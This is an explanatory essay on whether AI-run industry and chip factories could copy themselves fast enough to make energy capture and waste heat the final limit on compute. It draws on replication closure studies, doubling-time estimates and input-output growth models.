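# Self-replicating chip factories and energy as the final limit on compute

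## What the argument claims, and how a chip is made

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast growth in physical production that would begin once machines could do all the work of making more machines. Rich economies now grow by a few per cent a year, partly because a second factory is of little use without a second workforce, and nobody can manufacture workers. Robots controlled by artificial intelligence (AI) would remove that limit, since industry could build its workers along with its tools. Some researchers extend the idea to computing. They argue that if computer chip factories can multiply like the rest of industry, chips will stop being scarce, and the lasting limits on computing power will be how much energy people and machines can capture and how much heat they can shed.

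The argument has five premises.

1. Robots and AI can replace all human labour in industry. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot.
2. Industry without that labour limit can copy itself in a year or less. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), tentatively put the first doubling of the robot stock at around a year.
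3. Chipmaking can multiply at about the same pace. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and economic growth, defends this in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*.
4. Materials do not stop it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that people have used only a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper, aluminium and silicon.
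5. What remains is energy capture, and after it heat rejection. Shulman argues for this too, and 80,000 Hours presents waste heat as the limit on Earth that is hardest to engineer around.

Premise 3 has the best-informed doubters. An engineer at a Samsung chip factory argues against it in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do.) Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lends the doubt some support in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Dylan Patel*, which describes the supply of chipmaking machines as the main constraint on AI computing by 2030.

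The supporters are not independent of one another, so their agreement counts for less than four separate findings would. Davidson, Hadshar, MacAskill and Moorhouse all work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with pointing them to one of their two estimation methods, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his own work.

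They also disagree less with mainstream economists than the headline suggests. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the longer series behind his essay, Binder writes that a forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation will not happen. He grants that such a forecast may be right. His calculations assume premise 1.

The Forethought note, which is labeled rough, sketches three stages in industry's transition. AI first directs human workers, through phones and cameras for instance, and raises physical output perhaps tenfold. Robot factories then take over the manual work. Much later, atomic-scale machines might build things faster still. Shulman had described the first stage in 2023, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, saying that people would do manual work for the AI until there were enough robots. In all of these accounts, a whole array of factories copies itself,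 rather than any single robot, with each factory making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

Economists object to premises 1 and 2 on the grounds that production needs many tasks together, so the tasks that improve slowly hold back total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call these tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could take it up, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. This answers the objection well when the weak link is a shortage of workers, but poorly when it is a process that takes a long time whoever runs it. Chipmaking has many such processes.

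### From sand to a running accelerator

An accelerator is a chip specialised for the enormous amounts of parallel arithmetic in AI programs. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. The raw material for accelerators is quartz, a compound of silicon and oxygen. Electric furnaces use carbon to strip out the oxygen, which leaves silicon about 99% pure. Chemical plants turn this silicon into a volatile compound, distil it to purify it, and deposit the silicon as polysilicon, a mass of small crystals with at most about one foreign atom in a billion. Wafer makers melt the polysilicon, slowly draw one large cylindrical crystal out of the melt, saw it into wafers, which are discs 300 millimetres across, and polish them.

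A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers. A leading fab costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build, according to the Samsung engineer. It holds hundreds or thousands of specialised machines, in air with no more than 10 or 100 particles of half a micron or larger per cubic foot. The machines lay down a thin film, print a pattern on it, etch part of it away, implant other elements, polish and clean the wafer, then start the next layer. They build the transistors first and add the metal wiring on top. Older designs need hundreds of steps. The engineer says leading-edge designs need thousands, and a wafer can spend months in the fab.

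The printing is called lithography. A machine projects the pattern of a master plate, the photomask, onto a light-sensitive coating. A chemical developer then removes part of the coating, and etching carries the pattern into the film beneath. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light at 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the previous generation of machines, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the equipment. A laser produces the light by vaporising droplets of tin. Nearly every material absorbs light of this wavelength, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors instead of the lenses used in older machines. SemiAnalysis' *Embracing Chaos* covers the light source, mirrors, photomask, wafer stage, coating chemistry and the instruments that check the result. It describes a process that is full of uncertainty and imperfection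 but works in volume production.

The newest nodes, or generations of chip manufacturing process, depend on EUV machines. Manufacturers name nodes in nanometres (7, 5, 3), although the number no longer matches any particular length on the chip. Nodes with smaller numbers have denser circuits that use less energy per operation.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. In a long process, even small error rates at each step can greatly reduce it. Suppose a chip passes through 1,000 steps and each leaves it intact 99.9% of the time. About 37% of chips survive (0.999 to the power 1,000). With 99.99% at each step, about 90% do. This calculation treats the steps as independent, but real steps interact. The Samsung engineer gives the example of a change at step 50 that causes a defect at step 350. Fabs find such faults by running real wafers and looking at what went wrong.

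After the last layer, probes test each chip, a saw cuts the wafer apart, and a packaging plant mounts the good chips. For an AI accelerator, this means joining the processor to stacks of fast memory, which other fabs make using their own processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator released in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of this memory. Assemblers then build the packages into servers, often eight to a machine. *The AI Industrial Explosion* prices such a server at about $275,000 and adds roughly 60% for the data centre's building, cooling, power supply and network.

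Multiplying chipmaking therefore means multiplying this whole sequence, including the firms that make the machines. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that chipmakers expand slowly at present because fabs are risky investments when demand may fall, and because skilled staff take years to train. In an industrial explosion, he argued, demand would be close to certain and AI would supply the skill around the clock, at every point in the supply chain. The Samsung engineer accepts much of the argument about skill but still expects little to change, because machine assembly, test runs and the curing of concrete would take as long as they do now. Even with AI doing all office work at ten times human speed, and with capable humanoid robots, the engineer expects capacity for advanced chips to grow by 17–18% a year, doubling in a little over four years. The industry now projects growth of 14% a year.

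The two positions concern somewhat different situations. The engineer's forecast covers the next two to three years and something close to today's processes, while Shulman has in mind a later economy with far better engineers than any alive and designs chosen for speed of construction. The engineer also calls the growth figure a guess, and drafted the piece with heavy use of an AI model. When readers raised the same worry with Binder, he replied briefly that semiconductors are a small part of the physical capital that a fast-growing economy needs, so it can overbuild them and absorb the long lead times. He adds that he has not looked into it in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a broader sector of his data. That is a real weakness, since the data are American production accounts for 2017, a year or two before chipmakers began volume production with EUV.

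### Compute in watts, and the difference between stock and flow

Compute is computing capacity. The obvious unit is operations per second, but engineers and investors increasingly count it in watts, meaning the electrical power that the chips draw. They can do so because every operation costs energy:

operations per second = watts × operations per joule

The eight-GPU server in *The AI Industrial Explosion* performs about 30 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second and draws about 12 kilowatts, which is 2.5 × 10¹² operations per joule. One gigawatt would run about 83,000 of these servers, which together would perform 2.5 × 10²¹ operations per second. At Binder's all-in price of about $425,000 each, they would cost around $35 billion. Patel also measures compute in gigawatts on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He expects the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, and he estimated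 that OpenAI and Anthropic each had 2 to 2.5 gigawatts at the time of the interview.

Watts are convenient for an argument about energy because they measure chip consumption, power station output and waste heat on one scale. Practically all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. But the number of operations per second that a watt supports changes with each node and chip design, and what those operations can achieve depends on the software. Binder uses an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ operations per second plausibly suffice to match a human brain, within a range of four orders of magnitude. That much compute takes 400 watts on the server above, compared with 20 watts for a brain. A limit in watts is therefore more certain than any statement about how many human-equivalent minds could run within it.

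Fabs produce a flow of chips each year. The compute that the world can use is a stock, all the chips made so far that are still running. The two are easy to confuse, and what premise 3 has to mean depends on the difference. For example, if fabs made 20 gigawatts of chips a year and each chip lasted five years, the stock would climb to 100 gigawatts and stay there. For the stock to keep doubling every year, the flow must also double every year, which requires either twice as many fabs or twice the output from each. Growth in compute therefore depends on growth in fab capacity, which in turn depends on the output of the firms that equip the fabs.

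Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the distinction explains why AI chips have so far had little effect on economic growth. If one H100 roughly matches a brain in raw computation, making ten million a year adds about 0.125% to the 8 billion brains already at work. He had earlier said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the distinction also means a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards, while better software can improve the whole stock at once.

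Patel notes that a good part of Google's roughly $180 billion in capital spending for 2026 goes to deposits on turbines due in 2028 and 2029 and to data centres for 2027. Record investment in one year can therefore add little to the compute available that year.

### Three claims about energy

People who say that energy limits compute may mean that it does today, that it will while industry is growing very fast, or that it will in the end. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

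The claim that power limits compute today concerns turbines, grid connections and permits, which have no bearing on how much sunlight there is to collect. Patel's interview treats power as one of three bottlenecks, along with processors and memory, but one of its headings is that scaling power in the United States "will not be a problem". Prices for used chips also suggest that chips are a tighter constraint than power in 2026, though this may vary from site to site. Patel puts the cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years, and reports that some AI companies have signed new two- to three-year contracts for used ones at up to $2.40 an hour. If power were the scarcer input, operators would have reason to scrap old chips early and give the electricity to newer ones that do more with each watt, but they are paying extra to keep the old ones.

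During the period of rapid growth, energy is the limit if power plants multiply more slowly than fabs and robots. Binder gives some reason to expect this. In his model, electricity generation grows relatively slowly because it is already a large part of the economy and needs a great deal of capital, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants slows the whole economy further. But if advanced chip capacity takes four years to double, as the Samsung engineer's figures imply, even slow-growing electricity generation could keep ahead of the fabs, and chips would remain the limit.

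The claim that energy is the final limit on compute compares ceilings, so slow growth in chipmaking would only delay reaching the limit. The claim assumes that chipmaking keeps growing at some rate, that no material runs out first, and that people do not decide to stop. Sunlight then sets one ceiling, at thousands of times present energy use. Waste heat sets another, which new energy sources would not raise. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm the planet by about 25 degrees, not counting any warming from greenhouse gases.

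## Self-replication and closure

Premises 2 and 3 assume that industry, including chip factories, can copy itself. A single machine copies itself by building another machine with the same parts in the same arrangement. In an industry, the factories multiply as a group, and no single plant builds its own copy. For this reason, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) avoided the word "self-replicator" when they modelled a robotic industry on the Moon in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*. They define a self-replicator as a complete set of parts that stays together and makes another whole set before the next cycle begins, which neither businesses nor industries do.

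A looser definition of self-replication suits an industry better. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) counts a factory as doubled when its mass, energy output and machine production have doubled, even if the new half doesn't resemble the old. By this definition, an industry replicates if it can make more of everything it needs, in the right proportions, from raw materials and energy.

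### From von Neumann's constructor to a lunar factory

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of machine reproduction in the late 1940s and early 1950s. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes his best-known version, a machine with an arm and a memory tape, surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. The machine reads from the tape which part it needs, then picks up a part. It throws the part back if it is the wrong one and otherwise joins it to the copy it is building. When the body is complete, the machine copies its own tape into the new machine and switches it on.

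Von Neumann's tape describes only the machine's body, and the machine copies the tape without needing a description of it. This answers an old objection that a machine containing a full description of itself would need that description to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann later gave a formal demonstration of self-replication in a more abstract model, a grid of cells that can each take one of 29 states.

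Self-replication is therefore logically possible, but the machine is supplied with nearly finished parts. A claim that something replicates means little unless it specifies the starting materials. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that a robot could reproduce very easily if it only had to put a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. Freitas and Merkle (2004) add in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that robots 99.99% complete would be an expensive raw material, since some earlier factory would have to make them.

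In the summer of 1980 a NASA study team designed a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would build its own components from lunar soil. It would land on the Moon, unpack itself over a year into a disc 120 metres across, and then make 100 tonnes of components per working year. Robots weighing 4.4 tonnes in all would mine the soil, and another 12 tonnes of robots would melt it into paving. Chemical plants would separate the elements, a fabrication section would cast and machine the parts, and assembly robots would put them together under a 22-tonne canopy of solar cells. The seed would draw about 1.7 megawatts.

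Before doing most of the engineering, the team set the seed's mass at 100 tonnes, roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and chose a replication time of one year as a working assumption. The subsystem estimates then added up to 63 to 146 tonnes, a range consistent with the target but too rough to confirm it. In the growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because of the long lunar night, and the total reaches 1,024 seed units after 22 calendar years.

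Nobody had built a self-replicating factory by 2021, according to Shubov. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, a 2024 congress paper, proposes landing a 10-tonne seed and letting it grow to 100 tonnes before it replicates.

### Matter, energy and information

Closure is the share of its own needs that a replicating system can supply. Freitas and Gilbreath divide it into three kinds:

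- Matter closure: the system can extract, shape and assemble all the material that it consists of.
- Energy closure: it can generate enough energy, in the right form, to build itself.
- Information closure: it can direct all the work without outside control.

According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a factory with complete closure must make all its own components and all the tools that make those components. Freitas and Merkle credit Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit with nearly 100% closure in making cars, because it took in ore, coal and rubber and turned out finished cars. It still falls short of complete closure, because cars cannot build another car plant.

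The NASA team also asked whether a system could make enough of each part, and make it fast enough. To find gaps, it proposed that engineers list the parts the factory cannot make, add machines to make them, list the parts of those machines, and repeat. The list stops growing at some finite size if each part on it adds, on average, less than one new part, and otherwise it grows forever.

The last few per cent of closure require processing far more soil than the rest. The team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. Full closure took 2,984 kilograms with the 84 elements in the team's estimate for American industry, and 45 kilograms with a design restricted to 18 elements. Both passed 90% closure somewhere between 2 and 14 kilograms, because the common elements make up most of the product's weight, while the rare ones require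 most of the digging. The one-year replication time depends on the restriction to 18 elements. With the full range of elements, the team estimated that replication would take 100 to 1,000 years.

### Vitamins, and why they are usually chips

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had reached 90–96% closure, with the rest shipped from Earth. Engineers call these imports "vitamin parts", after vitamin C, which humans cannot make themselves. They are typically ball bearings, precision instruments and especially microelectronics.

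Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer, Friedman, who says it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of microchips. They put the ratio of equipment to product at about 35,000 to 1 by mass. A small colony would therefore do better to import microchips than the equipment to make them.

The NASA team nevertheless aimed for full closure of materials and parts, including chips. Its main table gives 3 tonnes for electronics fabrication, while an appendix that Freitas and Merkle cite gives 7 tonnes and about 20 kilowatts. Either figure is hard to reconcile with a present-day fab, which has hundreds or thousands of machines. The team was considering the simpler chips of 1980, and it did not show how every part of the chip shop would be made from lunar soil.

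Metzger and colleagues instead postpone chipmaking, because its equipment would be costly to launch and copying that equipment would take up much of a young industry's capacity. Their first shipment is about 7.7 tonnes of excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar cell maker, 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which operators control from Earth. This set is too small to copy itself. It builds a cruder and heavier second generation from poor alloys, and each later generation improves on the one before.

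Electronics arrive from Earth first as complete machines, then as boxes, and later as bare chips. The third generation makes 90% of its electronics locally, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth all of them. To make this possible, the third generation has to build 80 tonnes of construction equipment, which the fourth needs to build dust-free laboratories for lithography. The early lunar chips would be less dense than chips from Earth, a compromise that smaller fabs on Earth might also make.

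Under this plan, lunar industry needs 12 to 41 tonnes of imports in total, depending on how fast it grows. Metzger and colleagues also modeled versions in which lunar industry never makes chips, or never makes any electronics. In both, the launch mass rises exponentially, and they conclude that even tiny chips would become too expensive to ship within a few decades.

Their model is better evidence for this cost than for the remedy. They put the rising percentages of locally made electronics into the model as targets, and they extrapolate later generations from the first, which has no chip plant. They expect that after another couple of decades of progress in robotics, robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth, but they don't test this in the model.

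### What the last one per cent costs

Suppose a 100-tonne seed has 99% closure by mass and doubles repeatedly. With closure *c*, starting mass *M* and *n* doublings:

total imports = (1 − *c*) × *M* × (2ⁿ − 1)

| Doublings | System mass (tonnes) | Imports during the latest doubling (tonnes) | Total imports (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 16 | 31 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 512 | 1,023 |
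| 20 | about 105 million | about 524,000 | about 1.05 million |

If a 100-tonne system has 99% closure, then after ten doublings it has added 102,300 tonnes and imported 1,023 of them, about half during the last doubling. Imports grow as fast as the system. Halving the imported share allows one more doubling before imports reach any given level, and raising closure from 99% to 99.9% allows a little over three more.

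If the supplier cannot supply more than 512 tonnes per period, the system can add only 51,200 tonnes in each period, however capable the other 99% of it is. Its next doubling takes two periods and the one after that takes four. If the supplier does expand, but more slowly than the system, the system's growth eventually falls to the supplier's rate.

The same arithmetic applies on Earth, where freight is cheap and a chip's weight hardly matters. The Samsung engineer expects the capacity to make advanced chips to take about four years to double. If that is right and every robot needs a fixed quantity of these chips, the robot population cannot keep doubling every year. Diverting chips from phones and cars or designing robots that need fewer chips would help for a few doublings.

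### Printers, machine shops, cells and economies

The RepRap is an open-source 3D printer, begun at the University of Bath in 2005, that prints many of its own plastic parts. Its owner buys the motors, metal rods and electronics and assembles the machine by hand. The RepRap copies only the parts that are easiest to make, so its closure is low, even though people often describe it as self-replicating.

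In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a more ambitious proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, the engineer Carl Feynman (2024) describes an "Autofac", a metal shed one metre across that weighs about 50 kilograms and contains robot arms and small machine tools. The name comes from a Philip K. Dick story about automated factories that, as Freitas and Merkle recount, make miniature replicas of themselves. Feynman starts from an estimate that a machinist would need a year to build a complete machine shop. Tools at a fifth of normal size finish a part in a fifth of the time, and a robot works four times as many hours as a machinist, but he assumes it is half as fast. Each copy would therefore take a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

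An Autofac's inputs are, by weight, 92% steel and 6% lubricant and cutting fluid. The other 2% includes all the electronics, and the AI that directs the work runs in a distant data centre. Feynman imagines a billion Autofacs after three years, once they can make their own steel and electricity. Each would still need about a kilogram of non-steel parts, or about a million tonnes in total, including a billion sets of cameras, processors and motor controllers. The Autofac is a good case for fast replication of machine tools, but its five-week replication time covers only metalworking, and all its chips come from the outside economy.

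Bacteria show that a complete replicator can be extremely small, so closure does not always require great size. An *E. coli* cell weighs 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms. Freitas and Merkle estimate that making one from glucose takes about three times its weight in sugar, or 48 megajoules per kilogram of cell, and that describing it takes about 9.3 million bits, a little over a megabyte. But the cell makes all its parts by one kind of process, chemistry in warm water, whereas an industry needs furnaces, vacuum chambers and precision optics. The cell also depends on other organisms for its glucose.

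The world economy has full closure, because its own people and machines made everything in it. Friedman cited American factories as proof that closure is possible, but the example would now have to include other countries, since American fabs buy their EUV machines from the Netherlands. Critics objected that factories depend on people, who reproduce outside them. Freitas and Merkle replied that an economy that makes all its own structure replicates itself whether humans or computers control it.

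The definition of closure doesn't cover how fast a system can replicate. Workers take about twenty years to raise and train, so labour is in effect the input that present-day industry has to bring in from outside. Robots would replace that input with chips, because every new robot would need processors and sensors.

### The smallest industry that contains a fab

For chipmaking, the closure problem is to find the smallest set of industries that includes a fab and everything needed to build one. One way to look for this set is to use the NASA team's procedure, starting with a list of the fab's materials and machines and then adding whatever their makers need. The firms that make mirrors for EUV machines, for instance, need polishing tools and measuring instruments, and nearly all of this equipment contains chips, which leads back to the fab. The search ends when another round adds no new industry.

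The set of industries that a self-sufficient machine economy needs must be smaller than the world economy, since robots would not need farms, schools or hotels. How much smaller is an open question. Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that the minimum size was unknown, even for chips much simpler than those in an AI accelerator.

On Earth, the self-replicating set does not have to fit on a rocket or stand in one place. Metzger and colleagues allow a single laboratory to make chips for the whole Moon, and one lithography firm can likewise supply every fab on Earth. But that firm and each of its suppliers must expand as fast as the robots and power plants do. If one of them falls behind, the rest of the set must draw on stocks, find a substitute or slow to its pace.

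## Estimates of how fast an automated economy could double

An industry that makes all its own parts doubles once its capital (its factories, machines and infrastructure) has produced as much capital again. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give the basic relation for an economy in which machines can do all the work:

growth rate = s × A − d

The stock of machines grows at a rate of sA − d a year, where A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, s is the share of output that goes into new machines, and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. If each machine can build one more in a year, half of all output goes into new machines, and a tenth of the stock wears out each year, the stock grows at a rate of 0.4 a year and doubles in about 1.7 years (0.693 ÷ 0.4). Growth is exponential if A is constant. If better technology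 keeps raising A, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Researchers disagree about speed mostly because they disagree about A. They have estimated A from what robots would earn, how fast animals breed, and official records of what every industry buys.

### Robots that pay for themselves

Forethought's note describes three stages of growth. In the first, AI directs human workers, and output rises once and then levels off. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a tenfold rise, assuming workers become about twice as productive, firms are run about three times as well, and twice as many people work in manual jobs. Repeated doubling starts only in the second stage, with robot factories, at about one doubling a year. In the third, atomic-scale machines might eventually shorten the doubling time to days or weeks.

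Davidson and Hadshar reach the one-year figure by two methods. The first compares a year's production with the capital used to produce it. In 2022, American manufacturing produced value equal to a little under half that of its physical capital, so it would need about two years to match that capital. If it reinvested everything continuously, its capital would double in about 17 months, ignoring wear. The comparison leaves out labour costs, but Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh them, and they consider construction time a small factor. They also think AI management could cut the time by a factor of two to four, which brings the estimate to a year or less.

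The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night under expert direction might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this estimate because today's price includes only a small yearly charge for the factory. If firms now spread a factory's cost over ten years, doubling the robots every year would multiply that charge by ten. Building factories in weeks would raise the cost further. After these corrections and a reduction for cheaper cognitive labour, they again arrive at about a year. They give this method less weight than the first.

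It seems right to be cautious about treating a robot's payback time as the economy's doubling time. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, yet he estimates that the whole economy would take about a year to double. A robot would earn that much only while labour was scarce, and its earnings would fall as robots multiplied. A short payback time gives investors a reason to build the first robots, but it doesn't measure how fast steelworks, power stations and machine-tool makers could grow to supply the later ones.

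### Flies, rats and duckweed

If robots become cheaper as factories make more of them, the doubling time shrinks. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. Most are between one and ten, and the estimate for the economy as a whole is three. Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot stock to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

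Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each. Those three doublings take three years in total, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. The total stays under six years however many doublings follow. The formula sets no minimum doubling time, so that limit has to come from outside the formula.

Davidson and Hadshar use the doubling times of living things to estimate that robots could, at the very fastest, double in days or weeks. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to eventually build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains, and their population can double in days in the best conditions. Rats, a more cautious comparison, can double in about six weeks.

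These examples leave out most of what makes industrial replication slow. *E. coli*, flies and rats all need food that other organisms have made. A rat colony that doubles in six weeks may be eating grain that took a season to grow, but the doubling time measures only the growth of the colony. Duckweed, a tiny plant that can spread quickly across a pond, needs no such food because it builds itself from light, air and dissolved minerals. But like any organism, it doesn't need the furnaces and precision optics that an industry has to copy.

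Biology also can't supply a strict upper bound on the speed of doubling. An animal population that doubles in a week shows that some machinery of that complexity can do so, but other machinery might be faster, and machinery made of steel and silicon might be far slower. A one-week doubling time is also a long extrapolation. If the number of robots must double three times for each halving of the doubling time, going from a year to a week takes about 17 doublings, or roughly 140,000 times as many robots.

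### The economy as a table of recipes

The most detailed estimates come from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses input-output tables. These tables record how much each industry buys from every other industry, so each column lists the inputs for one industry's output, such as the steel, electricity and machining needed to make a dollar's worth of cars. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. As Binder recounts, Leontief used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

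The calculation needs three tables, or matrices, with a row for each good and a column for each industry.

- U, the inputs: the amount of each good that an industry uses up per dollar of its output.
- C, the capital: the amount of each good that an industry must hold as plant and equipment per dollar of yearly output.
- D, the depreciation: the amount of each good that an industry must buy every year, per dollar of output, to replace worn-out capital.

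Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. All output goes to one of four uses:

x = U·x + D·x + C·(yearly increase in x) + consumption

To find the fastest possible growth, set consumption to zero and let every industry grow at the same rate λ. The yearly increase in x is then λ·x, and the equation becomes

(I − U − D)·x = λ·C·x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is what remains of output after running costs and repairs, and the right side is what growth at rate λ requires. Mathematicians call this an eigenvalue problem: it has solutions only for certain values of λ, each with its own mix of industries. A theorem by Perron and Frobenius guarantees that only one of these mixes has positive output in every industry. Its λ is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest that the economy can sustain, and 1/λ is the number of years of output that it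 would take to copy the whole capital stock.

A made-up economy with two industries shows how this works. All its capital wears out at 10% a year.

| Per dollar of yearly output | Machinery industry | Construction industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery goods used up | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Machines held as capital | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Buildings held as capital | 1.00 | 0 |

Let r be construction output divided by machinery output, and let m = λ + 0.10, which covers both growth and wear. The two goods give two equations:

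Buildings: r = 1.00 × m

Machinery: 1 − 0.25 − 0.25r = m × (0.70 + 0.50r)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives 0.5m² + 0.95m − 0.75 = 0, which has solutions m = 0.60 and m = −2.5. The negative solution would require negative construction, so m is 0.60, λ is 0.50, and the economy doubles in about 1.4 years.

The result is easy to check. With machinery output of 100 and construction output of 60, the two industries use up 40 of the machinery goods. They have 100 in machines and 100 in buildings, and 10 of each wears out. That leaves 50 new machines and 50 new buildings, so both stocks grow by 50%. Growth depends on the right mix of machinery and construction as well as on good recipes. If construction output were only 20, the economy could add 62 to a stock of 80 machines but only 10 to its 100 of buildings, and the machinery industry would soon run out of buildings to house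 its machines.

### Growth rates for American industry

Binder solves the same problem for 398 American industries using 2017 data. The model counts roads, water systems and public power plants as capital, along with private property. Since many factories stand idle at night, the estimate depends on how many hours they run. "Emergency" operation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* means working around the clock, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. Each row below adds a cost to the rows above it.

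| Costs included | Rate at current operation (per year) | Rate at emergency operation (per year) | Rate with no stops at all (per year) | Doubling time at emergency operation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
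| Household consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 |

Binder expects a robot economy to run somewhere between emergency operation and no stops at all.

Replacing workers with machines slows growth surprisingly little. The model adds two industries, one making robot bodies at $30,000 each and the other running data centres, which together account for about 2% of output in the fastest-growing mix. But if both kinds of automated labour cost ten times as much, the emergency growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from under eleven months to a year and a half. Binder writes in his later essay that a tenfold cost increase would not significantly affect the growth rate, which seems to conflict with his own table.

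Consumption makes the largest difference and is the hardest to predict. Binder uses the Ramsey model, a standard way of weighing consumption now against investment for later, in which the growth rate becomes (λ − ρ)/η. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. Values of 0.1 for ρ and 1.5 for η reproduce the last row of the table to within rounding. Published estimates of η run from about 1 to 2, so consumption could reduce the growth rate by anything from very little to more than half.

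The American result does not seem to be a fluke. Using coarser data for 18 rich countries and assuming free labour, Binder finds rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. This range excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures he considers unreliable. He could not find usable data for China, the most obvious candidate for building robots quickly.

### Why lags matter more as growth speeds up

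In the table, lags reduce the emergency rate only from 0.70 to 0.59. A single-industry model shows that they would reduce the rate far more in a faster economy.

Suppose one unit of capital produces k units of new capital a year, all of it reinvested, and each new unit starts work only after a lag of τ years. Capital that enters service today left the production line τ years ago, when the stock was smaller:

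yearly increase in K at time t = k × K(t − τ)

If the stock grows at a steady rate λ, the stock τ years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of exp(−λτ). The yearly increase is also λ times today's stock. Putting the two together gives

λ = k × exp(−λτ)

The growth rate appears on both sides, so the equation has to be solved by trial or by computer. These are the results in units per year:

| k | No lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
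|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 20.00 | 5.31 | 3.49 | 2.21 | 1.35 |

With a lag of two years, making capital ten times as productive (k = 20 instead of 2) raises the growth rate λ only from about 0.60 to 1.35 per year, which shortens the doubling time from fourteen months to six. At k = 20, cutting the lag from two years to one would add more to the growth rate than the tenfold gain in productivity did. λ stays close to k when the lag is short compared with the doubling time, but rises only with the logarithm of k when the lag is long.

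Builders commit materials gradually, so the average wait between committing materials and finishing a factory is shorter than the construction time. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts this lag at half the construction time. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks that robot crews could finish most structures in three to six months, which would make the lag two or three months. By the same rule, a leading fab that takes two to four years to build has a lag of one to two years, not counting the time needed to raise its yield.

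### The years before the first doubling

The Von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, which no present economy has. In that mix, machinery makes up about 17% of output and primary metals nearly 7%, compared with 1.1% and 0.6% in the United States now. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder computes the quickest route from the present mix to the fastest-growing one while holding household consumption at today's level.

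He measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because everything needs energy and utilities are the slowest to expand of the industries that matter for growth. Even if new plants started working the day they were paid for, utility output would take 2.4 years to double. With an average lag of a few months, it would take about four years. In a case with a half-year lag and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3, because by then the economy has nearly reached the ideal mix.

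A higher savings rate cannot shorten the doubling time much. Above a rate of about 70%, growth is limited by how quickly the makers of machinery, metals and buildings can expand their own plants. Tearing down existing capital for parts would save a few months at most, because most of it is in use or is housing.

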